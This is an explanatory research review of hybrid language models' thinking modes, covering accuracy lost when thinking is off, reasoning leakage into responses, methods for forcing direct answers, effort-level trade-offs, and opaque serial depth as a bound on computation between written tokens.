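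*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to hybrid models in non-thinking mode, and their accuracy in that mode rose. By intervening on the models' weights and internal activity, the researchers traced a large part of the gain to behaviour the models already had in thinking mode, which training had made easier to express with thinking off. A higher non-thinking score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at answering directly.

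None of these results measures direct answers separately, so there is much better evidence that length penalties shorten written reasoning than that they make models do that reasoning internally. The small Llama model's lost accuracy suggests that internal computation doesn't quickly make up for the missing written reasoning, at least for a model of that size under that length penalty. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

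Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked whether the shortened text still explains the answers. They trained two Qwen3 models and one Olmo3 model with the three length rewards described above, and measured how much a chain of thought helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. It helped significantly less in 11 of 15 cases, as one would expect if reasoning had moved out of the text. But in most of the cases where the measure fell, more than half of the loss arose because the trained models had become less consistent, giving different answers when asked the same question again, which no explanation could have predicted. In one case, a Qwen3 model's chain of thought became 65% shorter and slightly more useful for prediction.

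## How much accuracy is lost when thinking is switched off?

Switching off a hybrid model's thinking can lower its accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on competition maths, but by almost nothing when it predicts how someone answered a survey. On a few tasks, accuracy goes up. The fairest comparisons use the same weights in both modes, so differences in size or knowledge can't explain the result.

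The strongest current models always have thinking enabled, so they have no non-thinking score for comparison. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked first in the October index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluator, with a score of 58 at max effort.

Most tests let a model write out its working in the response even with thinking off, so the gaps below show only the accuracy lost by turning thinking off. Accuracy would probably fall further if the model wrote out no working at all.

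### Which tasks lose the most

*DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for V4-Pro, the larger of two V4 models, in each of its three modes. The last column shows the share of the points the model misses in Non-think mode that it recovers in Max mode.

| Task | Non-think | High | Max | Gain, Non-think to Max | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (HMMT, February 2026) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 63.5 | 93% |
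| Retrieval from a million-token text (MRCR) | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 36.7 | 85% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 17.2 | 63% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 27% |

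Maths and programming problems need many steps that build on one another, and a single forward pass handles such chains badly. Exam questions often depend on one or two pieces of knowledge, which the model can recall without writing anything down. Thinking recovers a much smaller share of the points missed without thinking on MMLU-Pro than in maths, so the high starting score only partly explains the small gain there.

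The gap also depends on difficulty. On Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, thinking raises V4-Pro's score from 0.4 to 38.3. This is a smaller gain than on HMMT, mainly because the model still fails most of the Apex problems with thinking on. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes bugs in real software and can run code between steps, the gain is only 7 points.

One result suggests that non-thinking scores depend partly on how much a model writes in its response. V4-Flash is smaller than V4-Pro, has far less knowledge, and scores only 23.1 on the factual questions in Non-think mode. Yet it scores higher than V4-Pro on HMMT in that mode, 40.8 to 31.7, possibly because it writes out more of its working when thinking is off.

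The long-text result in the table is more surprising, because finding something in a text doesn't seem to require much reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports even larger gaps on two simple tasks, with 300 inputs for each. When a Qwen model had to find the record at a given position in a long list, thinking raised its accuracy from 13.0% to 97.7%. When it had to count the records in a category, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 96.0%. A Gemma model also improved, from 26.3% to 78.0% on the first task and from 30.3% to 61.7% on the second.

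*Counting on Thinking* (2026) helps explain such gaps. It tested models on sequences of letters in which every position should have counted equally. When the models answered directly, their answers depended heavily on the last few letters, slightly on the first few, and very little on the rest. After thinking, they weighted all positions almost equally. Both modes started from the same sequence, so the difference arose between the last letter and the answer. Even after thinking, the models' attention to the original letters was concentrated on the two ends when they answered, so the more even weighting presumably came through the text they had written while thinking.

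*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B on a group of conversation benchmarks. Thinking raised both models' scores on most of them, but it also increased average output from 344 tokens to about 1,270 for Gemma and from 372 to about 2,050 for Qwen. In thinking mode, Qwen wrote 1.6 times as much as Gemma but had a lower average score.

"Thinking on" produces different amounts of reasoning in different companies' models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used the lightest thinking setting in each of five model families, and the average number of reasoning tokens per call still differed by a factor of about 100. If switching thinking off lowers accuracy by 5 points in one family and 15 in another, the difference may therefore reflect how much thinking was switched off more than how much the models depend on it.

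### Why thinking helps with facts

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it, so thinking might help even with a question that only requires recall, such as where a band played its first show.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, up to 100 times each with reasoning on and off. The models were more likely to get a question right at least once with reasoning on. Questions that needed several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main reason reasoning helped.

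Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with this filler. On a second set of questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens to compute something that the text didn't record. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens didn't raise accuracy further on SimpleQA-Verified, and filler never matched real reasoning.

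Second, the model recalled related facts while reasoning. When the researchers gave the model a short list of these facts with reasoning off, it recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. However, reasoning that contained made-up facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Thinking helps most with facts that are hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that, among facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored, thinking improved recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

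### Where thinking changes little or hurts

Language models read tokens instead of letters, which makes spelling tasks awkward for them. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested several such tasks, including whether a string reads the same backwards. Qwen3.6-27B gave these results on 800 strings:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
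| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples in the prompt, the model recognised 91% of true palindromes without thinking and 77% with it. It got nearly all the other strings right in both modes, so thinking had biased it towards answering no. Larni and colleagues suggest that a reasoning trace adds more noise than help when a model can already do a task, but that doesn't explain why thinking helped when the prompt had no examples. The examples may have disrupted the model's thinking, perhaps because they paired each question with an answer but no reasoning.

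On four of the tasks, Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off, but it had little room to improve. On another task, the eight models in the study had to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. Given four examples, none got more than 6.75% right in either mode.

Thinking also makes little difference to accuracy when models imitate survey respondents. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three models information about 500 participants in a long-running German survey and had the models predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. Thinking changed average accuracy by no more than 2 points for any model, though it made two of the three better at ranking respondents, for example by satisfaction or income. With thinking on, the models took 3 to 21 times as long per prediction.

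Only Gemma 4 used the same weights in both modes, and its average combines two kinds of input on which thinking had mostly opposite effects. Thinking lowered its accuracy at all five levels of detail when it worked from a written summary of each person, but raised it at four of the five when it had the person's original answers. Perhaps thinking helps the model compare exact answers but leads it to infer too much from a summary.

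Reasoning could also improve accuracy by only a limited amount. In a test, Qwen 3 scored about 65% with no information about the person, because many people give the most common answer.

### Judging sources

Models still make some mistakes after a long chain of thought. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention. One source backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when about 3.5 points would be realistic.

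The models treated impossible statistics almost like valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting source), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Yet when given only the retention claim and instructions to review the statistics, it identified the flaw every time.

Thinking didn't solve the problem. In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5 questioned the statistic in only 15.4% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious, then decided to give the source significant weight. Telling models exactly which statistical checks to make didn't help them distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones either. Opus 4.5 became more sceptical of both.

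Pradhan and Goley then used probes on two open models to test what information was available before and after reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, the probes could distinguish professional-sounding methods from inappropriate jargon. They couldn't distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, though they could when the models read a claim by itself. After the reasoning, the signal for methods was weaker, and the probes still performed close to chance on validity.

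This suggests that the models largely form their view of a source's credibility while reading the prompt, in forward passes that produce no text. The reasoning then starts from that view and rarely overturns it. The trace would show the model endorsing the source, sometimes after expressing doubt, but not the cue that made the source seem credible. The probes don't rule out that reasoning has some influence, since they detect only some kinds of internal information. But a model can misjudge a source before it writes anything and then fail to correct the mistake in its reasoning or answer.

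### How effort curves flatten

Most of the gain from thinking comes at the lower effort levels. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with ten attempts per problem, and on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with four attempts per question. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the four models that share the same five effort settings.

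| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, AIME | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GPQA | 72.6 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
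| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

On AIME, GPT-5.6 Sol gains 41.4 points when reasoning effort rises from none to low, but only 3 more from low to xhigh. Its score at low already leaves little room for improvement. Luna starts lower and keeps improving at higher effort settings, so on harder problems Sol's score would probably level off at a higher setting too.

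Sonnet 5 does better with thinking off than at low effort on both tests. This may be because it writes out its working in the response when thinking is off, but keeps everything short at low effort. Differences in visible working could also explain why, with thinking off, Terra scores far below Luna on AIME but above it on GPQA. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so its scores at the lower settings are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

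More reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026) tested a Sol model and a Gemini model on 200 six-step questions about images of physical apparatus. Moving from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results also varied by scene, rising from 40% to 100% on pendulums and falling from 70% to 50% on stressed materials. Each of those scenes had only ten questions, so the fall is a difference of two answers.

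Extra thinking can also make answers arrive too late. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 decisions about when to stop and detected no improvement between medium and high effort. The model answered within ten seconds 99.8% of the time at low effort and 91.1% of the time at high effort.

A flat curve across effort levels may mean that the model isn't thinking. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 choose between pairs of options at every effort level. The model thought on none of the prompts at the two lowest levels, 3.3% at high effort, and about a fifth at the top level. Its choices hardly changed between levels, but it made most of them without thinking even at the top level, so this is weak evidence about what thinking would do.

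### Can users tell when high effort helped?

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after buying it. Car repair is a typical example, because a customer whose car runs afterwards still can't tell whether it needed the repair. Similarly, a user who gets a correct answer at high effort can't tell from it whether low effort would have failed.

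For a single answer, this is true almost by definition, and the researchers argue for it without studying any users. Their results show that guessing would be unreliable. When Inkling, an open model, went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 21 more questions but failed all four attempts at five it had solved before. Some of these losses are probably chance. Unnecessary effort is also expensive. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

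Users may not notice the difference that higher effort makes, even where they can check the result. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that high effort increased the share of verifiable references from 78.3% to 84.8%, which is about one more in a list of 20.

The claim is too strong for repeated work. A developer with a few hundred similar tasks and a way to recognise correct answers can run them at two effort levels and compare the results, as Sun and colleagues did. The researchers also write that users can't observe how much reasoning they receive, but OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens for each request. Developers have to trust that number, and they can't tell from it whether the reasoning was useful.

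### What choosing when to think is worth

Thinking helps some tasks far more than others, so using it only where it helps most can save most of the tokens and lose little accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a model faces 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones. It gets 98% of the easy ones right when it answers directly and 99% with thinking. On the hard ones, thinking raises its accuracy from 30% to 80%. A direct answer takes 50 tokens, and an answer with thinking takes 2,000.

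| When the model thinks | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.6% | 5,000 |
| On 30 questions picked at random | 82.3% | 63,500 |
| Only on the 30 hard questions | 92.6% | 63,500 |
| Always | 93.3% | 200,000 |

Thinking only on the hard questions uses about a third of the tokens needed to think on every question, and lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. Thinking on the 30 hard questions rather than a random 30 raises accuracy by 10.3 points without using more tokens.

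Skipping thinking lowers the chance of a correct answer by an average of 50 percentage points on a hard question, but by only one point on an easy one. If the model mistook six of the hard questions for easy ones and skipped thinking on them, its accuracy would fall from 92.6% to 89.6%. A model that is unsure whether a question is hard should therefore think, unless tokens are very expensive.

Real models have difficulty choosing how much effort to use. Sun and colleagues had models read descriptions of command-line tasks and pick the lowest effort level that would be enough, without attempting the task or explaining the choice. Their choices were not consistently better than random ones. Models trained to adapt their thinking may do better than models that are only instructed to.

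An alternative is to start at the lowest effort level and retry at the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, this cut the typical model's costs by 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA, and every model got at least as many answers right. The comparison favours starting low, because only that method gets a second attempt. When Sun and colleagues allowed both methods a second attempt on a set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% at $3.80 per task by starting low, and 79.9% at $6.04 per task by using xhigh effort both times. Starting low also requires a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer. Programmers often have tests that do this, but someone asking for advice usually has no equivalent.

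## Does switching thinking off stop the written reasoning?

Models often keep writing out their reasoning when thinking is switched off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues call this reasoning leakage and illustrate it with Qwen3-8B's answers to an AIME 2024 problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle. With thinking off, the model left its thinking block empty but wrote a step-by-step solution in its response. Partway through, it wrote "Wait", rejected its own result, and ended with the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it correctly answered 113.

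The switch controls only the thinking block, so the model can write out its working in the response instead. In this example, the prompt also asked the model to "reason step by step", so it was partly following instructions.

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes a few tokens at most. If a model in non-thinking mode writes thousands of tokens before answering, it is still reasoning in writing, so its non-thinking score overstates what it can do without written reasoning.

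### How much Qwen3 writes with thinking off

Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that was never hybrid. They tested the models on AIME 2024, MATH500 (school and competition problems) and GPQA (science questions). Besides accuracy and length, they counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The last column divides their totals by the number of answers, assuming ten per question, as their figures imply.

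| Test | Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,394 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 16.7 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.9% | 958 | 0.1 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
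| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 59.1% | 7,451 | 33.4 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 47.9% | 1,365 | 0.3 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

With thinking switched off, the model still wrote out its working on AIME problems, but mostly without hesitating. Reflective words became 66 times rarer, while the text shortened by a factor of only 2.8.

Reflective words are therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning remains. Wang and colleagues also had another model, gpt-oss-20b, judge whether responses contained reasoning, and it found some in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking responses from three Qwen3 models. They present this as support for the word count, but in that test Qwen3-8B's non-thinking responses to the 500 problems of MATH500 contained only 113 reflective words. This means at most 23% of the responses included one, yet the judge found reasoning in 92%. *Do Thinking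 Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) concludes that models can reason effectively without such words, which would explain the mismatch.

The number of reflective words also varies between runs of the same model. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues report two results for the standard Qwen3-4B on AIME with thinking off. In one, answers averaged 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflective words. In the other, they averaged only 4,636 tokens but 2.54 reflective words.

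Researchers don't agree on what counts as leakage either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests hybrid models on images, counts a response as leakage if it says that an object faces left and then retracts that, but doesn't count a polished solution with numbered steps. This rule is sensible for judging whether users get a tidy answer, but it doesn't help measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because a tidy step can contain an intermediate result just as well as a hesitant one.

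The same problem affects the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the Path-Lock paper treats as an example of genuine direct answering. The judge found no reasoning in the model's responses, but they averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME, and it is hard to see what those tokens could contain other than written working.

### Does training on both modes cause the leakage?

Qwen3-8B is newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as well as hybrid, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of hybrid training. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues trained models from one base model on 80,000 examples each. The model trained only on non-thinking examples scored 53.1% on MATH500, with 430 tokens and no reflective words per answer. The hybrid model in non-thinking mode scored 77.4%, with 2,971 tokens and about 13 reflective words per answer. Learning to think had changed how the model answered with thinking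 off, making its answers more accurate but also about seven times as long.

They then looked for ways to reduce the leakage in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model. The thinking examples came from DeepSeek-R1, and the non-thinking examples came from NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. Even a model that imitated the non-thinking examples perfectly would therefore write out steps.

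More training data made the non-thinking answers shorter, and so did training in two phases, with thinking first, instead of shuffling all the examples together. These are the Qwen model's results on MATH500 with thinking off:

| Training examples | Accuracy, shuffled | Tokens, shuffled | Accuracy, two phases | Tokens, two phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.1% | 2,214 | 47.3% | 870 |
| 40,000 | 62.1% | 1,438 | 43.5% | 799 |
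| 80,000 | 63.2% | 1,086 | 51.9% | 640 |
| 140,000 | 63.9% | 776 | 63.6% | 586 |

Two-phase training with up to 80,000 examples lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points. It shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy only when it used 140,000 examples. The original model had scored 75.0% with 609 tokens, so every trained version did worse than the original in non-thinking mode.

More data also had a weaker effect outside maths. On GPQA, the Qwen model's non-thinking answers shrank from 5,503 tokens to only 4,583 as the training set grew from 20,000 to 140,000 examples. The Llama model's answers fell to 987 tokens with 80,000 examples, then rose to 3,353 with 140,000.

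Wang and colleagues recommend two-phase training with 140,000 examples, which they say preserves accuracy. It does on MATH500, but not on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths exam questions. Compared with shuffled training on 80,000 examples, it cut non-thinking answers on MMLU-STEM from 2,014 tokens to 957 and accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%. The simplest explanation is that the leaked reasoning accounted for those 20 points.

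### Giving each mode its own pathway

Path-Lock Expert, the design that gives each mode its own copy of each layer's small network, tests whether the leakage comes from the modes sharing weights. On AIME, it halved the length of non-thinking answers and cut reflective words from 6.01 per answer to 0.35. On GPQA, it cut reflective words from 5.34 per answer to 0.23 and shortened answers from 2,514 tokens to 736. Accuracy on GPQA stayed at 46%, so most of the leaked text on those science questions seems to have been useless.

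The AIME answers were still long, probably because of the model that Wang and colleagues started from. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a non-thinking model, which here means that it has no separate thinking block, but it averages 9,932 tokens on an AIME problem and gets 63.3% right, about the same as the hybrid Qwen3-4B with thinking on. Adding "/no_think" to the prompt only reduced its answers to 7,950 tokens.

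The separation worked much better when training started from a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of this model only on non-thinking examples and gave another copy the two pathways. On MATH500, the two-pathway model with thinking off scored 64.5% using 368 tokens, and the non-thinking-only model scored 64.3% using 358. On AIME, the two-pathway model scored 3.3% using about 1,200 tokens, and the non-thinking-only model scored 4.7% using about 900. Separate pathways can therefore produce a non-thinking mode that behaves as if the model had never learned to think, but that mode scores very low on hard maths.

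In another experiment, they retrained the two-pathway design on non-thinking answers that a stronger model had condensed to remove the reasoning. AIME accuracy in non-thinking mode fell from 40.0% to 3.3%. They argue from this result that the design's gains don't come from imitating a stronger model's style. The drop also suggests that the higher score depended on written reasoning, though the paper is unclear about whether both versions started from the same model.

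### Pushing a model towards thinking

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested more directly whether thinking behaviour produces the higher scores. They recorded the internal activity of three small hybrid models in both modes and calculated the average difference between the modes. They then added this difference to each model's activity while it answered with thinking off. The models wrote more reflective words and closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes on competition maths, without any change to their weights.

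Further training in non-thinking mode had made the models more accurate in that mode and moved their internal activity towards that of thinking mode. When Liu and Honavar also tried removing this shift, between 42% and 79% of the improvement disappeared. Shifts in a random direction had almost no effect, so the loss probably didn't come from general damage to the models. The intervention changes both the internal activity and the text that follows from it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better computation inside each pass and how much from more written reasoning.

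### How researchers force a direct answer

The most obvious way to stop a model from writing out its reasoning is to tell it not to. Baherwani and colleagues told models to answer immediately with only a number, and in most tests showed them ten solved examples in that format. But models sometimes reason anyway, especially on harder problems. If the researchers keep those replies, the score overstates how well the models do without written reasoning.

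Discarding the replies that contain written reasoning doesn't remove the bias, because the replies that remain are mostly answers to easy questions. Researchers can instead limit replies to a few tokens, which leaves the model no room to reason through the question. But a reply that starts with reasoning is then cut off before it reaches an answer. Marking it wrong makes the score too low, because the model might have got the question right if it had answered at once.

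An invented example shows how large these errors can be. A model is given 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. If it answered them all without written reasoning, it would get 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, or 55% overall. But when told to answer at once, it still reasons in writing on 10 of the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones, and gets all 50 of these right.

| What the researchers do | Calculation | Score |
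|---|---|---|
| Keep every reply | 38 direct and 50 reasoned answers right out of 100 | 88% |
| Discard replies that contain reasoning | 38 right out of the 50 left | 76% |
| Cut replies short and mark unfinished ones wrong | 38 right out of 100 | 38% |
| Get a direct answer to every question | 55 right out of 100 | 55% |

Real tests show the same effects. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before answering arithmetic problems, the model reasoned openly in about 60% of its replies. Of the remaining replies, 67.4% were correct. In two set-ups that almost eliminated open reasoning, accuracy was 58.3% and 57.0%. Discarding the replies with open reasoning had therefore inflated the score by about 10 points.

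The evidence on output limits is less direct. Liu and Honavar allowed very long responses but counted any that were cut off at the limit as wrong. When they pushed one model hardest towards thinking, its responses reached the limit more often and its accuracy fell 4 points from its peak. A limit of a few tokens would cut off far more responses.

Prefilling, or starting the model's reply with "Answer:", avoids much of this because the most natural next token is then the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues used this method, Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in only a fraction of a percent of replies, so they had almost nothing to discard.

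Prefilling can still make a score too low if it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. An unexpected "Answer:" might lower accuracy in the same way that an empty block did in *S1Arena-MM* when it followed a request to think. Prefilling can also make a score too high if the model gives a number, then checks and corrects it, and the grading program accepts the corrected version.

The format of the prompt can matter even more. Qwen3.5-397B got none of a set of four-digit multiplications right without solved examples, and 90.6% with ten. When the researchers put a list of animal names before each answer, accuracy fell to zero because the model wrote at length instead of keeping to the short format. Neither score of zero is good evidence of how well the model can multiply. The software that runs the model also affected accuracy, since the model scored 99.3% on the same problems on another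 company's servers.

Some developers don't allow prefilling, so Baherwani and colleagues couldn't use it with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Instead, they had to discard replies that contained written reasoning. Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, by far the largest gain in the study. But the model had reasoned openly in about 90% of its replies with filler, so the 91.7% describes only the remaining tenth. Much of the 30-point gain probably comes from which replies were kept.

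Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 that discard every reply with thinking in it have the same weakness. Researchers can at least report how many replies they discarded and give a second score that counts them as wrong. In the invented example, the two scores would be 38% and 76%, a range that contains the true figure of 55% but is too wide to be very useful.

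## How much computation fits between one written token and the next?

Tests of direct answers only work if researchers can stop a model from reasoning in writing, and with the strongest models they mostly can't. A network's design also provides evidence, because it limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it has to write a token. Researchers can estimate that limit without running the model.

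### Many steps at once, few in a row

With enough workers, some tasks take very little time. Finding the largest of 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 comparisons, but 512 people could each compare two numbers at the same time, keep the 512 larger ones, and repeat with those, finishing after ten rounds. Complexity theorists believe extra workers help far less with some tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions when chance affects what each one leads to.

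A forward pass can do many calculations in parallel but few in sequence. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, with thousands of numbers for each token, but the layers have to run in order. Results that haven't been written out as tokens can only move from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of dependent steps can cross from token to token but can go through the layers only once.

Suppose each step of a calculation takes a model two layers. A model with 62 layers can then do 31 dependent steps in one pass. If it writes the result as a token, the next pass starts at the first layer and can do 31 more. A calculation with 300 such steps needs ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before its answer, unless it finds a shortcut.

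### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this limit into a number, which they call opaque serial depth. They break a network's computation into elementary operations, or gates. A gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of the computation is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels of gates, rounded up, because separate pairs can be added at the same time.

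The example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
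| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Extra width lets a network do more at once but barely lengthens the chain. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the total only to 11, because adding eight numbers takes just one more level than adding four. A third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13.

The researchers turn depth into opaque serial depth by marking some points in the computation as readable and taking the longest stretch that doesn't pass through one. In a standard language model, every token counts as readable, so the longest stretch is a single forward pass.

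Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a table of every possible input and its answer, which would be shallow but enormous. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so researchers construct one that works and report its depth as an upper bound.

### What a longer context adds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

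| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, only 10 of the 62 layers attend to the whole context. The others attend to a fixed window of recent tokens. Each of the 10 sums over the whole context twice, and doubling the context adds one step to each sum, or 20 steps in total. Going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 raises the bound from about 11,520 steps to 11,662, or roughly 1%.

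Writing 1,000 tokens has a far larger effect because a single chain of steps can run through all 1,000 passes, for a total of about 11.5 million steps. The opaque serial depth hardly changes, though, because the chain passes through a token about every 11,500 steps.

Each step is tiny, so 11,500 of them for one token is less thinking than it sounds. One layer of the 27B model takes about 185 steps, roughly three-quarters of which go into adding up long lists of numbers.

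The totals also depend on the method. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, put the bound for Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. They let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, packed two of the model's 16-bit numbers into each, and ran some operations in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published an automatic calculator that gives 5,728 for the same model.

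The calculator is less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, which have many small networks in each layer and use only a few for each token. It gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, which has this design, but 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which doesn't. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the calculator counts a sorting operation that only makes the software more efficient.

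Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than others, because they calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it on only 512 tokens of text. The comparison can't separate the effect of the experts from the effect of having fewer layers.

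### When the chain bypasses the text

Some designs pass information from one token to the next without turning it into text. The table shows how their opaque serial depth grows with the number of layers (L), the number of tokens or unwritten thoughts (T), and the width of the network (D). The last column gives the values for 60 layers, 1,024 tokens and a width of 4,096. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the ratios between these values are meaningful.

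| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,320 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 13,008 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × T × (log T + log D) | 1,351,680 |

A recurrent network carries a running summary from each token to the next within a layer, so every token can lengthen the chain of sequential steps a little. Some modern recurrent layers, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, add less depth than this suggests. Software usually runs them one token at a time, but a parallel method gives the same result in far fewer sequential steps. Depth is a property of the function, not of the program that computes it, so Sheffield and colleagues count these layers as only a moderate increase in depth.

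In continuous latent reasoning, which Meta's COCONUT uses, the model feeds its last layer's output straight back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Each unwritten thought adds a full forward pass to the sequential computation between written tokens, so 1,000 thoughts make it 1,000 times as long.

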